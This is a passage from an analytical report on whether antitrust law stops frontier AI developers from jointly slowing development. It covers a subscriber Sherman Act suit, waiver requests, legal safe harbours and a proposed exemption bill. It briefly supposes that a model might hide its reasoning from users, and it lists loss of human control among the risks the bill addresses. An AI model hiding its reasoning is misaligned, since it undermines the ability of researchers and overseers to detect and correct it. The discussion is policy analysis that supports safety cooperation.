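Read literally, this is a request for official assurance that the companies may talk. It would let Anthropic and Google discuss how long a delay would be useful, but it would not clearly let them agree to one, which carries far more legal risk. Amodei may have expected the government to approve or impose any limits that came out of the talks, or he may have thought that talking alone would make the companies' plans similar enough. In the second case, a court might still find that they had an agreement.

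Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, most of the commercial disadvantage of slowing down disappears when everyone does it, and the remaining obstacles are distrust and the law. His statement therefore lends some support to the antitrust explanation. It also helps the plaintiffs, who say they are suing over a group of competitors all slowing down and keeping their relative positions.

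### Why OpenAI thought it needed none

Lehane said that companies in other industries, such as airlines, had often helped each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Airlines may share sensitive information when it concerns safety. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the Obama administration also made clear that companies may share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks, and that some experts thought AI safety work could fall under the same guidance.

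Both comparisons support sharing information, but not slowing down together. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to fly less. They are a discouraging precedent for a joint limit on output. In 2015, passengers accused the four largest U.S. carriers of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. Their evidence included executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline", and a judge let the case go ahead. American Airlines and Southwest later paid a total of $60 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

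It is not clear what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on during those weeks. Lehane described it only as coordination on safety, and the other two companies did not immediately comment. The three had reportedly been discussing an industry standards body, which may have been part of the same work. Published accounts of Lehane's briefing do not mention release dates, computing power or a limit on the pace of development. His description could cover either comparing tests or talking about slowing down.

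OpenAI also seems to have been less sure of the law than Lehane sounded. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company had approached members of Congress to find out whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal.

The two companies may therefore have disagreed less than it appeared. Both seem to have thought that ordinary safety work was lawful and that a joint slowdown might not be. They differed mainly on whether some conversations needed legal protection first. Each also had a reason for its position. Anthropic wanted the government involved, so it had an incentive to stress the legal obstacle. OpenAI had already been talking to its rivals for weeks, and Lehane could hardly have announced those talks and then said they required a waiver.

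Even so, if two companies with expensive lawyers can read the same statute and reach different conclusions about a conversation, the legal risk of that conversation depends partly on how cautious each company is. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been very cautious in practice, since Lehane says it was already in the talks when its chief executive asked for the waiver. Antitrust law evidently did not stop these rivals from discussing safety, though it may have kept them from discussing the pace of development.

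### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone else in the country who pays for any of them. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly.

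#### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs allege an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas most plaintiffs in conspiracy cases have to guess at what happened in private. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's briefing as confirmation. According to Stan, they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

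Competitors can in principle reach an agreement through public statements. Section 1 doesn't require a signature or a secret meeting, and an executive can communicate terms to rivals as effectively through the press as by telephone. But the replies of 12 September accepted very little. Musk and Hassabis endorsed only an opinion and a direction, respectively. Altman accepted a specific proposal, for embedded evaluators, but Anthropic had already adopted it alone, and it doesn't limit what anyone sells. None of them named a length of delay, a model or a level of computing power.

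Besides citing the public replies, the plaintiffs allege that a working group had operated since July, according to a ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt (2026) published. If that group existed and discussed pace, the executives' agreement on a single Saturday would look much less spontaneous.

#### The waiver request as evidence

The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver under the heading of consciousness of antitrust risk. They argue that the companies showed they understood the conduct as coordination when they asked whether it would be lawful, and showed intent when they went ahead without an exemption. The plaintiffs add that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act, anticipating the defence that the government required the conduct.

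The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption, which is protected lobbying, but a judge can still admit the request as evidence. Its value as evidence is doubtful, because a company that has already formed a cartel would normally keep quiet about it. Amodei's sentence better fits a company that wants to cooperate but has not yet agreed to anything, and so asks for permission first.

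Altman's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests that OpenAI intended to act before it had permission. But he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety and had just mentioned safety requirements. The plaintiffs need a judge to read his statement as a decision to go ahead with a joint slowdown.

The argument has an unfortunate side effect even if it fails. If asking for legal clearance becomes evidence of guilt, careful companies will ask less often, and the government will hear less about their plans.

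#### The claimed harm and the relief sought

The plaintiffs say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Subscribers pay partly for a steady supply of better models, so an agreement to improve models more slowly gives them less for the same price. Antitrust law recognises a loss of quality or innovation as a harm, and developers themselves advertise new models as a reason to subscribe.

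The amount is much harder to establish. Between the essay and the lawsuit, someone paying $20 a month would have spent about $4. If the alleged agreement had made the service 5 percent less valuable from the start, that person would have lost about 20 cents. For ten million subscribers, the loss would be $2 million, or $6 million after tripling, and the tripled sum would grow by about $1 million a day while the agreement lasted. Even a 20-cent loss by 18 September is doubtful, since none of the four companies is known to have delayed a model because of the essay.

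The plaintiffs also want an injunction, a court order to end the alleged agreement. To get one, they need to show only a threatened loss, so they could win it even if their claim for damages failed. An injunction could affect safety more than damages would, because a broadly worded order might make the companies wary of any conversation about when a model is ready.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding jointly among themselves to slow down. They accept that any developer may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They do not ask the court to make the companies keep racing. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

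#### How strong the case is

The plaintiffs' best argument is that they can point to a proposal among competitors to limit the rate of progress. Amodei wrote and published it, and the heads of three rivals praised it the same day. One of those rivals then disclosed weeks of private contact with two of the others. The subscribers in *Twombly* had nothing comparable. If a court found that the companies had agreed to such a limit, it could well regard the limit as an output restriction.

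The plaintiffs' weakest point is showing that there was an agreement. A company can lawfully want the same thing as a competitor and say so. A court would need some reason to believe that each company had committed to slow down because the others would, and the three short replies to Amodei's essay contain no terms that a company could commit to. The case is weakest against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not name as part of the talks.

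An earlier case about airlines suggests what could happen. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors on a conference call that the airline was ready to charge passengers for their first checked bag, but would rather follow its main competitor, Delta, than lead. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The airlines won in 2017, after years of discovery, because the evidence was consistent with Delta having decided on its own.

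The AI plaintiffs can point to a more explicit invitation than AirTran's passengers could, but the passengers could point to a fee that both airlines had charged. A judge could reasonably dismiss *Buist* for lack of any similar act, or let the plaintiffs search the companies' files for one. Dismissal seems somewhat more likely, at least for SpaceXAI, unless the allegations about a working group are detailed.

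The companies' later conduct gives the plaintiffs a little more to cite, since they could argue that the companies were carrying out the pact. OpenAI stopped training again in late September and shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. But OpenAI acted after problems with its own agents and models, and Anthropic acted two months later. Developers carrying out a joint plan would probably have acted closer together in time.

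The press had reported no ruling by early December 2026. That is unsurprising, since defendants in federal court often take two months or more to file their first response, and the judge then needs time to decide.

### The dispute over motive

Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they also offer a way to structure safety talks while Washington lacks what they consider real leadership. If Hanley and Rao are right that talks can begin now, the companies don't need an exemption for the safety work they say is urgent. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, was harsher, calling the large developers oligopolies and "a cartel by another name" and saying they were using fear to get the competition rules bent in their favour.

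Commentators differed on what the companies would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to go public, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A joint slowdown would have protected that lead. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the calls for pacing might be sincere but thought they would also be strategically useful, because they would give the companies time to reduce the "overhangs" created by rapid advances in their models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

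They also had a political reason. Congressional elections were 51 days away, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and other legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

These accounts don't all fit the same companies. Protecting a lead could explain why Anthropic would want a slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for OpenAI, which had fallen behind Anthropic. OpenAI had more to gain from spending less, and Altman had just said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A commercial motive also doesn't show that the fear is insincere. Amodei has warned about these risks for years, even when people accused him of hype for doing so.

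The cynical accounts, if true, also conflict with the view that commercial cost prevents a joint slowdown. If slowing down together would preserve Anthropic's lead, cut OpenAI's spending and keep Congress away, the companies should want to do it. Something else must then be stopping them, and antitrust law is an obvious candidate.

Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down without the government, the public would know that their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". This test is unfair to a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, since such a company could still refuse to go first. It was also odd for Sacks to propose it, since he spent the same day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. But both companies later took steps that partly met the test, OpenAI within two weeks and Anthropic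 in November.

Other people think the legal barrier is real. Some of the legal experts Yildirim cited agreed that an industry-wide pause could amount to an output restriction. The antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly opposed an exemption, but one of those opponents conceded that without one, fear of legal risk could discourage useful cooperation. Another specialist thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. A third, whose view was closer to Hanley and Rao's, said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, wrote that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

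The broader the exemption the companies want, the more suspicious their request looks. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. By October, according to Law360, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Either the request had grown or its critics had started describing it less generously. The word "ruse" suits a broad exemption better, since it would protect the companies from lawsuits over the kind of agreement that could make them money. The word suits a narrow waiver badly because, although companies could still use the protected conversations to collude, an official who attended them or read the minutes would make that harder.

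### Conduct before and after the lawsuit

If the lawsuit frightened the companies, we would expect them to stop talking about joint limits after 18 September and turn to steps each could take alone. At first sight, they did. In September, Amodei wanted developers to coordinate on limits to the rate of progress. His second essay, at the end of November, combined proposals for legislation with voluntary steps by Anthropic, and Mowshowitz covered the two under separate headings. The plaintiffs had said they would accept both laws and unilateral steps.

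The timing makes the lawsuit a less convincing cause of the companies' later steps. OpenAI had paused part of its training in August, a month before anyone sued. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the same essay that the plaintiffs treat as an offer to collude, and Amodei had called for government involvement from the beginning. The companies were already using the legally safe routes, and their later steps were larger versions of the earlier ones.

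The government's reaction complicates this further. By 15 September, three days before the lawsuit, Trump had ridiculed the effort and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said he was deeply suspicious of an exemption. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, would not say whether he supported one. A company that thought it needed official permission could see that it was unlikely to get it soon. It would have turned to unilateral steps even if no subscriber had sued, and those steps would still be an effect of antitrust law, but not of *Buist*.

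The lawsuit did not scare the companies out of dealing with each other. All four defendants signed the White House Accord on 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. AI companies also kept asking for an exemption in October, although the plaintiffs had already used such a request against them. Both activities carry fairly little legal risk, so they don't show that the companies would also have risked a joint limit on pace.

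The bigger change came before the lawsuit, when Altman and Amodei moved towards supporting a slowdown. In 2023 Altman dismissed a six-month pause and Amodei saw little point in one, but by September 2026 both were calling for a slower pace. The statute was the same, and the legal environment had, if anything, become slightly less favourable to collaboration, because the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on it in 2024. But the behaviour of the models, the speed of AI research, the mood in Congress and the companies' own finances had all changed.

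Until the summer of 2026, the heads of the largest developers showed little sign of wanting to slow down together. A legal ban has little effect on people who don't want to do what it forbids, so this is evidence against antitrust law as the reason there was no joint slowdown before then. That reasoning applies much less to the months that followed, when the executives said they wanted a slower pace and some of them had asked whether the law allowed it, but no joint limit appeared.

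Suppose the chance of no joint limit by December was 90 percent if antitrust law was the main obstacle and 80 percent if commercial cost was. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations and then saw no limit would be only 53 percent confident in the antitrust one. The two probabilities are close because twelve weeks is a short time for four rivals to negotiate a slowdown, with or without legal obstacles. Evidence that the companies had drafted a limit and dropped it on legal advice would be far more informative. Any such draft is probably in the internal messages that the *Buist* plaintiffs will see only if the judge lets their case proceed.

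## Legal protection on offer, and what companies did when the law changed

A company unsure whether it may work with a rival on safety can ask the Justice Department or the FTC before it starts, or rely on one of two statutes that protect some kinds of cooperation. If antitrust law is holding developers back, we would expect them to use this protection, and to cooperate less when the government takes some of it away.

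### What a company can already get

| Protection | What the companies file | Time | What they gain | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A description of conduct they have not yet begun | Often months | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Suits by customers and states, and by the department if it changes its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | A question about a specific proposed action | Often months | The view of the Commission or its staff, with some protection for companies that rely on a Commission opinion in good faith | Suits by customers and states |
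| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The members' names and the venture's aims, within 90 days of a written agreement | No approval needed | Actual instead of triple damages | Government suits, actual damages and any limit on output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Nothing | Immediate | An antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats and defences | Anything outside cybersecurity, plus price fixing and boycotts |

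The Justice Department issues business review letters only for future conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been doing their safety work for weeks when OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026, so a letter could not have cleared that work. The letters were also unavailable for a time. The department announced on 8 July 2026 that it would restart the programme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

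Both agencies pledged to answer requests faster during the COVID-19 pandemic (Lent and Keskey, 2020, *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19*). The Justice Department aimed to resolve public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and it could offer AI developers the same turnaround.

Companies that notify the agencies of a research venture owe less if they lose a lawsuit over it. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers who together lose $120 million, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million, plus costs and fees. Congress also guaranteed that courts would judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, even if the companies don't notify anyone. The binding contract for mutual testing that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 looks like a good candidate for this protection, which makes antitrust an even weaker explanation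 for its collapse.

A joint pause would not qualify, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, if they have a time limit and are reviewed.

The cybersecurity law is the simplest to use but covers the least. If OpenAI learns how thieves are trying to break into the servers that hold its model weights, it can warn Google at once. The exemption probably doesn't cover a warning that OpenAI's newest model lies to testers, since nobody is attacking a computer.

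Congress gave that law an expiry date, let it lapse for about six weeks in October and November 2025, and then revived it temporarily. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a later bill, still treated the protection as current law in July 2026. A company relying on it would need to check whether Congress has extended it since.

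### Whether any developer has asked

Web and news searches found no AI safety request to either agency from a frontier developer or the Frontier Model Forum. The searches did not cover the agencies' own lists of letters or the Federal Register, where notices of research ventures appear, so they may have missed a filing. A request for a review letter could also be pending but not yet public, because the Justice Department normally publishes a request only when it answers.

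Most companies that ask for a review letter want to form a joint venture or share business information, according to ProMarket, so a request from AI developers would not be unusual. In September 2026 a senior American official came close to inviting one. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported the official as saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

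There are innocent reasons not to request a letter. The letters restarted only in July. A company also has to describe a specific plan, which it can't do if it only wishes everybody would slow down. An unfavourable letter would help any subscribers or states that sued. Companies being sued over a public request for a waiver may not want to make another public request.

These reasons justify not asking the department about a joint pause much better than they justify not asking about modest safety work. A company that asked about a pause could expect a discouraging answer, so we can infer little from its silence. But the Frontier Model Forum's members could ask a much narrower question about the countermeasures to distillation that, by Meserole's account, they have been too cautious to discuss. If they haven't asked the department about any of these, they may think that the answer would come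 too late, or that the countermeasures aren't worth the trouble.

Suppose the chance of seeing no request by December was 70 percent if antitrust law was the main obstacle to cooperation, and 90 percent if commercial cost was. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations would be 56 percent confident in the cost explanation after seeing no request. A search of the agencies' records could strengthen or overturn this evidence.

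### The withdrawn guidelines and the 2026 inquiry

Before December 2024, the agencies' collaboration guidelines included "safety zones", which gave companies some reassurance without their having to ask anyone. The law firm Pillsbury describes the zones as a way to make enforcement more predictable. The agencies would ordinarily leave a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and would ordinarily leave joint research alone if at least three similar independent efforts remained outside it.

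The 20 percent zone would have been of little use to the largest developers, but the research zone might have helped some of them. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there are exactly five, a joint research project could include only two of them and still fit the zone, because three had to remain outside the project. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, so the guidelines never protected a joint pause.

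The agencies said they withdrew the guidelines because the guidelines no longer provided "reliable guidance", a phrase quoted in ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). According to the American Action Forum, the agencies advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. Felstead noted that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. Ferguson can want guidelines for everyone and still distrust a special exemption for AI companies without contradicting himself.

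On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The FTC gave examples such as joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing. AI safety was not among them, but several groups raised it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets and light regulation, wrote specifically to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. Just Security lists similar requests from RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which study national security; from scholars at two free-market institutions; and from the Law Reform Institute, which had developed the proposal behind the bill Senator Schiff later introduced. Groups that want less antitrust enforcement in general also have a reason to raise AI safety, because it is a sympathetic example. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and the security researchers reached a similar view from a different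 starting point.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which is often sceptical of antitrust enforcement, asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone. It also wanted a 25 percent zone for research, with a two-year grace period. It discussed AI safety, but thresholds like these would mostly protect small developers. A safety project that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed either threshold, and those three build many of the models that people worry about most.

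The American Antitrust Institute, which supports vigorous enforcement, argued in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) that a sensible wrongdoer would prefer a secret cartel to a public written agreement. It added that executives would try to disguise a cartel as a collaboration only if they were confident that the excuse would work. The comments concern collaborations in general, but their reasoning implies that a published safety agreement deserves less suspicion than a private understanding. It also implies that if guidance made safety a dependable excuse, a published agreement would become a better disguise for a cartel.

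State attorneys general asked for clearer guidance on when sharing information breaks the law, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. But they opposed fixed safe harbours and wanted enforcers to assess each arrangement as a whole. That approach would preserve the attorneys general's freedom to sue and leave company lawyers with much of their present uncertainty.

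No frontier developer appears on Just Security's list of those who asked for AI guidance. The list is incomplete, and companies may have preferred to speak through trade associations. The Forum's policy against lobbying may explain its absence. If the developers stayed silent, they passed up an easy and lawful chance to fix a problem that several of them had complained about for years.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have issued replacements by early December. In the Chamber's November survey, one antitrust specialist who preferred guidance to a statute pointed out that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw when technology makes it obsolete. That is an advantage in AI, but the companies have already seen one set of guidelines withdrawn.

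### Official signals and a proposed exemption

Officials gave developers mixed signals in 2026. In March Baasch advised enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI. He called it a blessing that the developers' models kept overtaking each other, but that reason for restraint holds only while the developers keep competing. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that he was open to "creative solutions" but also had to stop unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment specifically on the companies' joint work against distillation but said that the department monitors the area, which would probably worry a cautious company lawyer.

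Ferguson gave his reply to the September waiver request as his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy, Godoy reported. But Ferguson runs the FTC, so the companies still learned what to expect from him.

Some members of Congress were more encouraging. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect two kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help each other with certain AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The listed risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure,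 loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself.

A developer willing to extend the government's voluntary 30-day review of new models to 90 days might fear losing customers to rivals that allowed only 30. Under the bill, several developers could notify the department and then all agree to 90 days. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay.

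The protection would be weaker in court than it first appears. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. If four developers delayed their models by three months and saved several billion dollars in computing costs, subscribers could argue that the savings were a substantial part of the purpose, and the judge might let them search the companies' files for evidence. The Justice Department could also stop a delay by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example because it let Chinese developers catch up.

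The bill also has weaknesses for customers. Its explicit reminder that companies may not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts covers information sharing but not agreed delays. The notices would be confidential, so the public might not learn that chatbots were improving more slowly because companies had agreed to delays.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists 14 endorsers, and Google is the only frontier developer among them. Google's statement praised the rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, but did not mention delays. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the list is weak evidence of indifference, since companies often support bills privately and Amodei asked for a narrower waiver seven weeks later. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust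 exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow version of the exemption in the annual defence policy bill. There is no sign that Congress has enacted it.

### Whether cooperation fell

| Date | Law and official signals | Cooperation between developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The agencies withdraw their collaboration guidelines | None announced |
| March 2025 | No replacement | The Forum's members sign their information-sharing agreement |
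| June to August 2025 | No replacement | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models |
| October and November 2025 | The cybersecurity exemption lapses for about six weeks | No public sign that sharing stopped |
| February 2026 | The agencies open their inquiry | The Forum reports that members have exchanged jailbreaks and other flaws |
| April 2026 | Assefi says the department monitors AI collaboration | The press reports joint work against distillation |
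| July 2026 | Review letters restart, and senators introduce an exemption bill | Employees of rival developers publish a joint petition |
| September 2026 | Ferguson voices suspicion, and subscribers sue four developers | OpenAI discloses safety work with two rivals, and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| October 2026 | The administration calls the exemption request "moat-digging" | Companies keep asking for an exemption |
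| November 2026 | No new guidelines known | Ten companies sign the Paris Call, and Anthropic delays a training run alone |

Visible cooperation rose after the guidelines were withdrawn. The Forum's members signed their agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Both projects involved direct dealings between competitors, and the companies went ahead without the guidelines' partial reassurance about such dealings.

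This is weak evidence against the view that a small loss of legal clarity is enough to stop cooperation. Most of the legal work on the Forum's agreement probably took place while the guidelines were still in force. Models were also becoming more capable and easier to misuse, which gave companies more reason to cooperate each year. They might have cooperated even more if the guidelines had stayed in force, but there are too few events before and after the change to tell.

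The comparison also cannot show what developers would do if a joint pause became legal. The guidelines never protected a pause, so their withdrawal left its legal risk almost unchanged. The statutes that matter most to a pause stayed the same throughout the period.

### Contacts that never happen

The dates in the table cover only cooperation that companies announced or journalists discovered. If antitrust law mainly stops researchers from talking to each other, the public would not see its largest effect. Just Security makes this argument in detail, and it deserves more weight than the lack of public evidence might suggest.

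Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic discovers that a certain kind of question makes Claude hide its reasoning. The researcher knows someone at Google and wants to ask whether Gemini does the same. First a company lawyer has to find out what the message would reveal, whether it concerns an unreleased model, and what Google might do with the answer. The analysis depends on the facts, so approval for one message doesn't settle the next. By the time the lawyer replies, the researcher has moved on and may not bother to ask next time.

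Even the company's own records would understate the problem. Suppose 100 contacts of this kind would be useful in a year. If researchers ask permission for only 20 and the lawyers approve 18, the lawyers can truthfully report a 90 percent approval rate. But 82 conversations never happen, and the files show only two refusals.

The lawyers may be behaving sensibly, since people will ask who approved a conversation if it leads to a lawsuit, but are unlikely to blame a lawyer if a rival never receives a warning. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Small companies may have an even harder time, because they have fewer lawyers to spare and don't belong to the Forum.

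There is good evidence that this has happened before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies issued a statement that April to reassure them, but companies were still uncertain enough that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption in December 2015. Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal. Its main benefit was to let lawyers approve an exchange without a long analysis.

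There is less direct evidence for AI. Employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns when they speak off the record, according to a Just Security article that argues for the exemption bill. Company lawyers also protect trade secrets, so a researcher who hears that "legal said no" may not know which concern decided the matter. An antitrust exemption would remove only the antitrust concern. The information-sharing agreement should have made some contacts easier since March 2025, because the Forum's members now have a channel that their lawyers have approved.

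Still, the argument is plausible, and it fits Meserole's account of how cautiously the Forum's members approached distillation. It is a good explanation for the absence of warnings, informal questions and small joint experiments. These take companies little effort, and many researchers would probably welcome them. A statement from the agencies, like the one in 2014, would also help most in these cases.

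The argument does less to explain why there has been no joint pause. Chief executives would negotiate a pause, and they can have as much of their lawyers' time as they want, so they would not drop a plan worth billions of dollars over a two-week wait for approval. But a pause also depends on safety researchers who can judge whether a rival's tests are sound and whether to believe its promises. If lawyers have kept those researchers apart for years, their employers will find it harder to trust each other when they need to.
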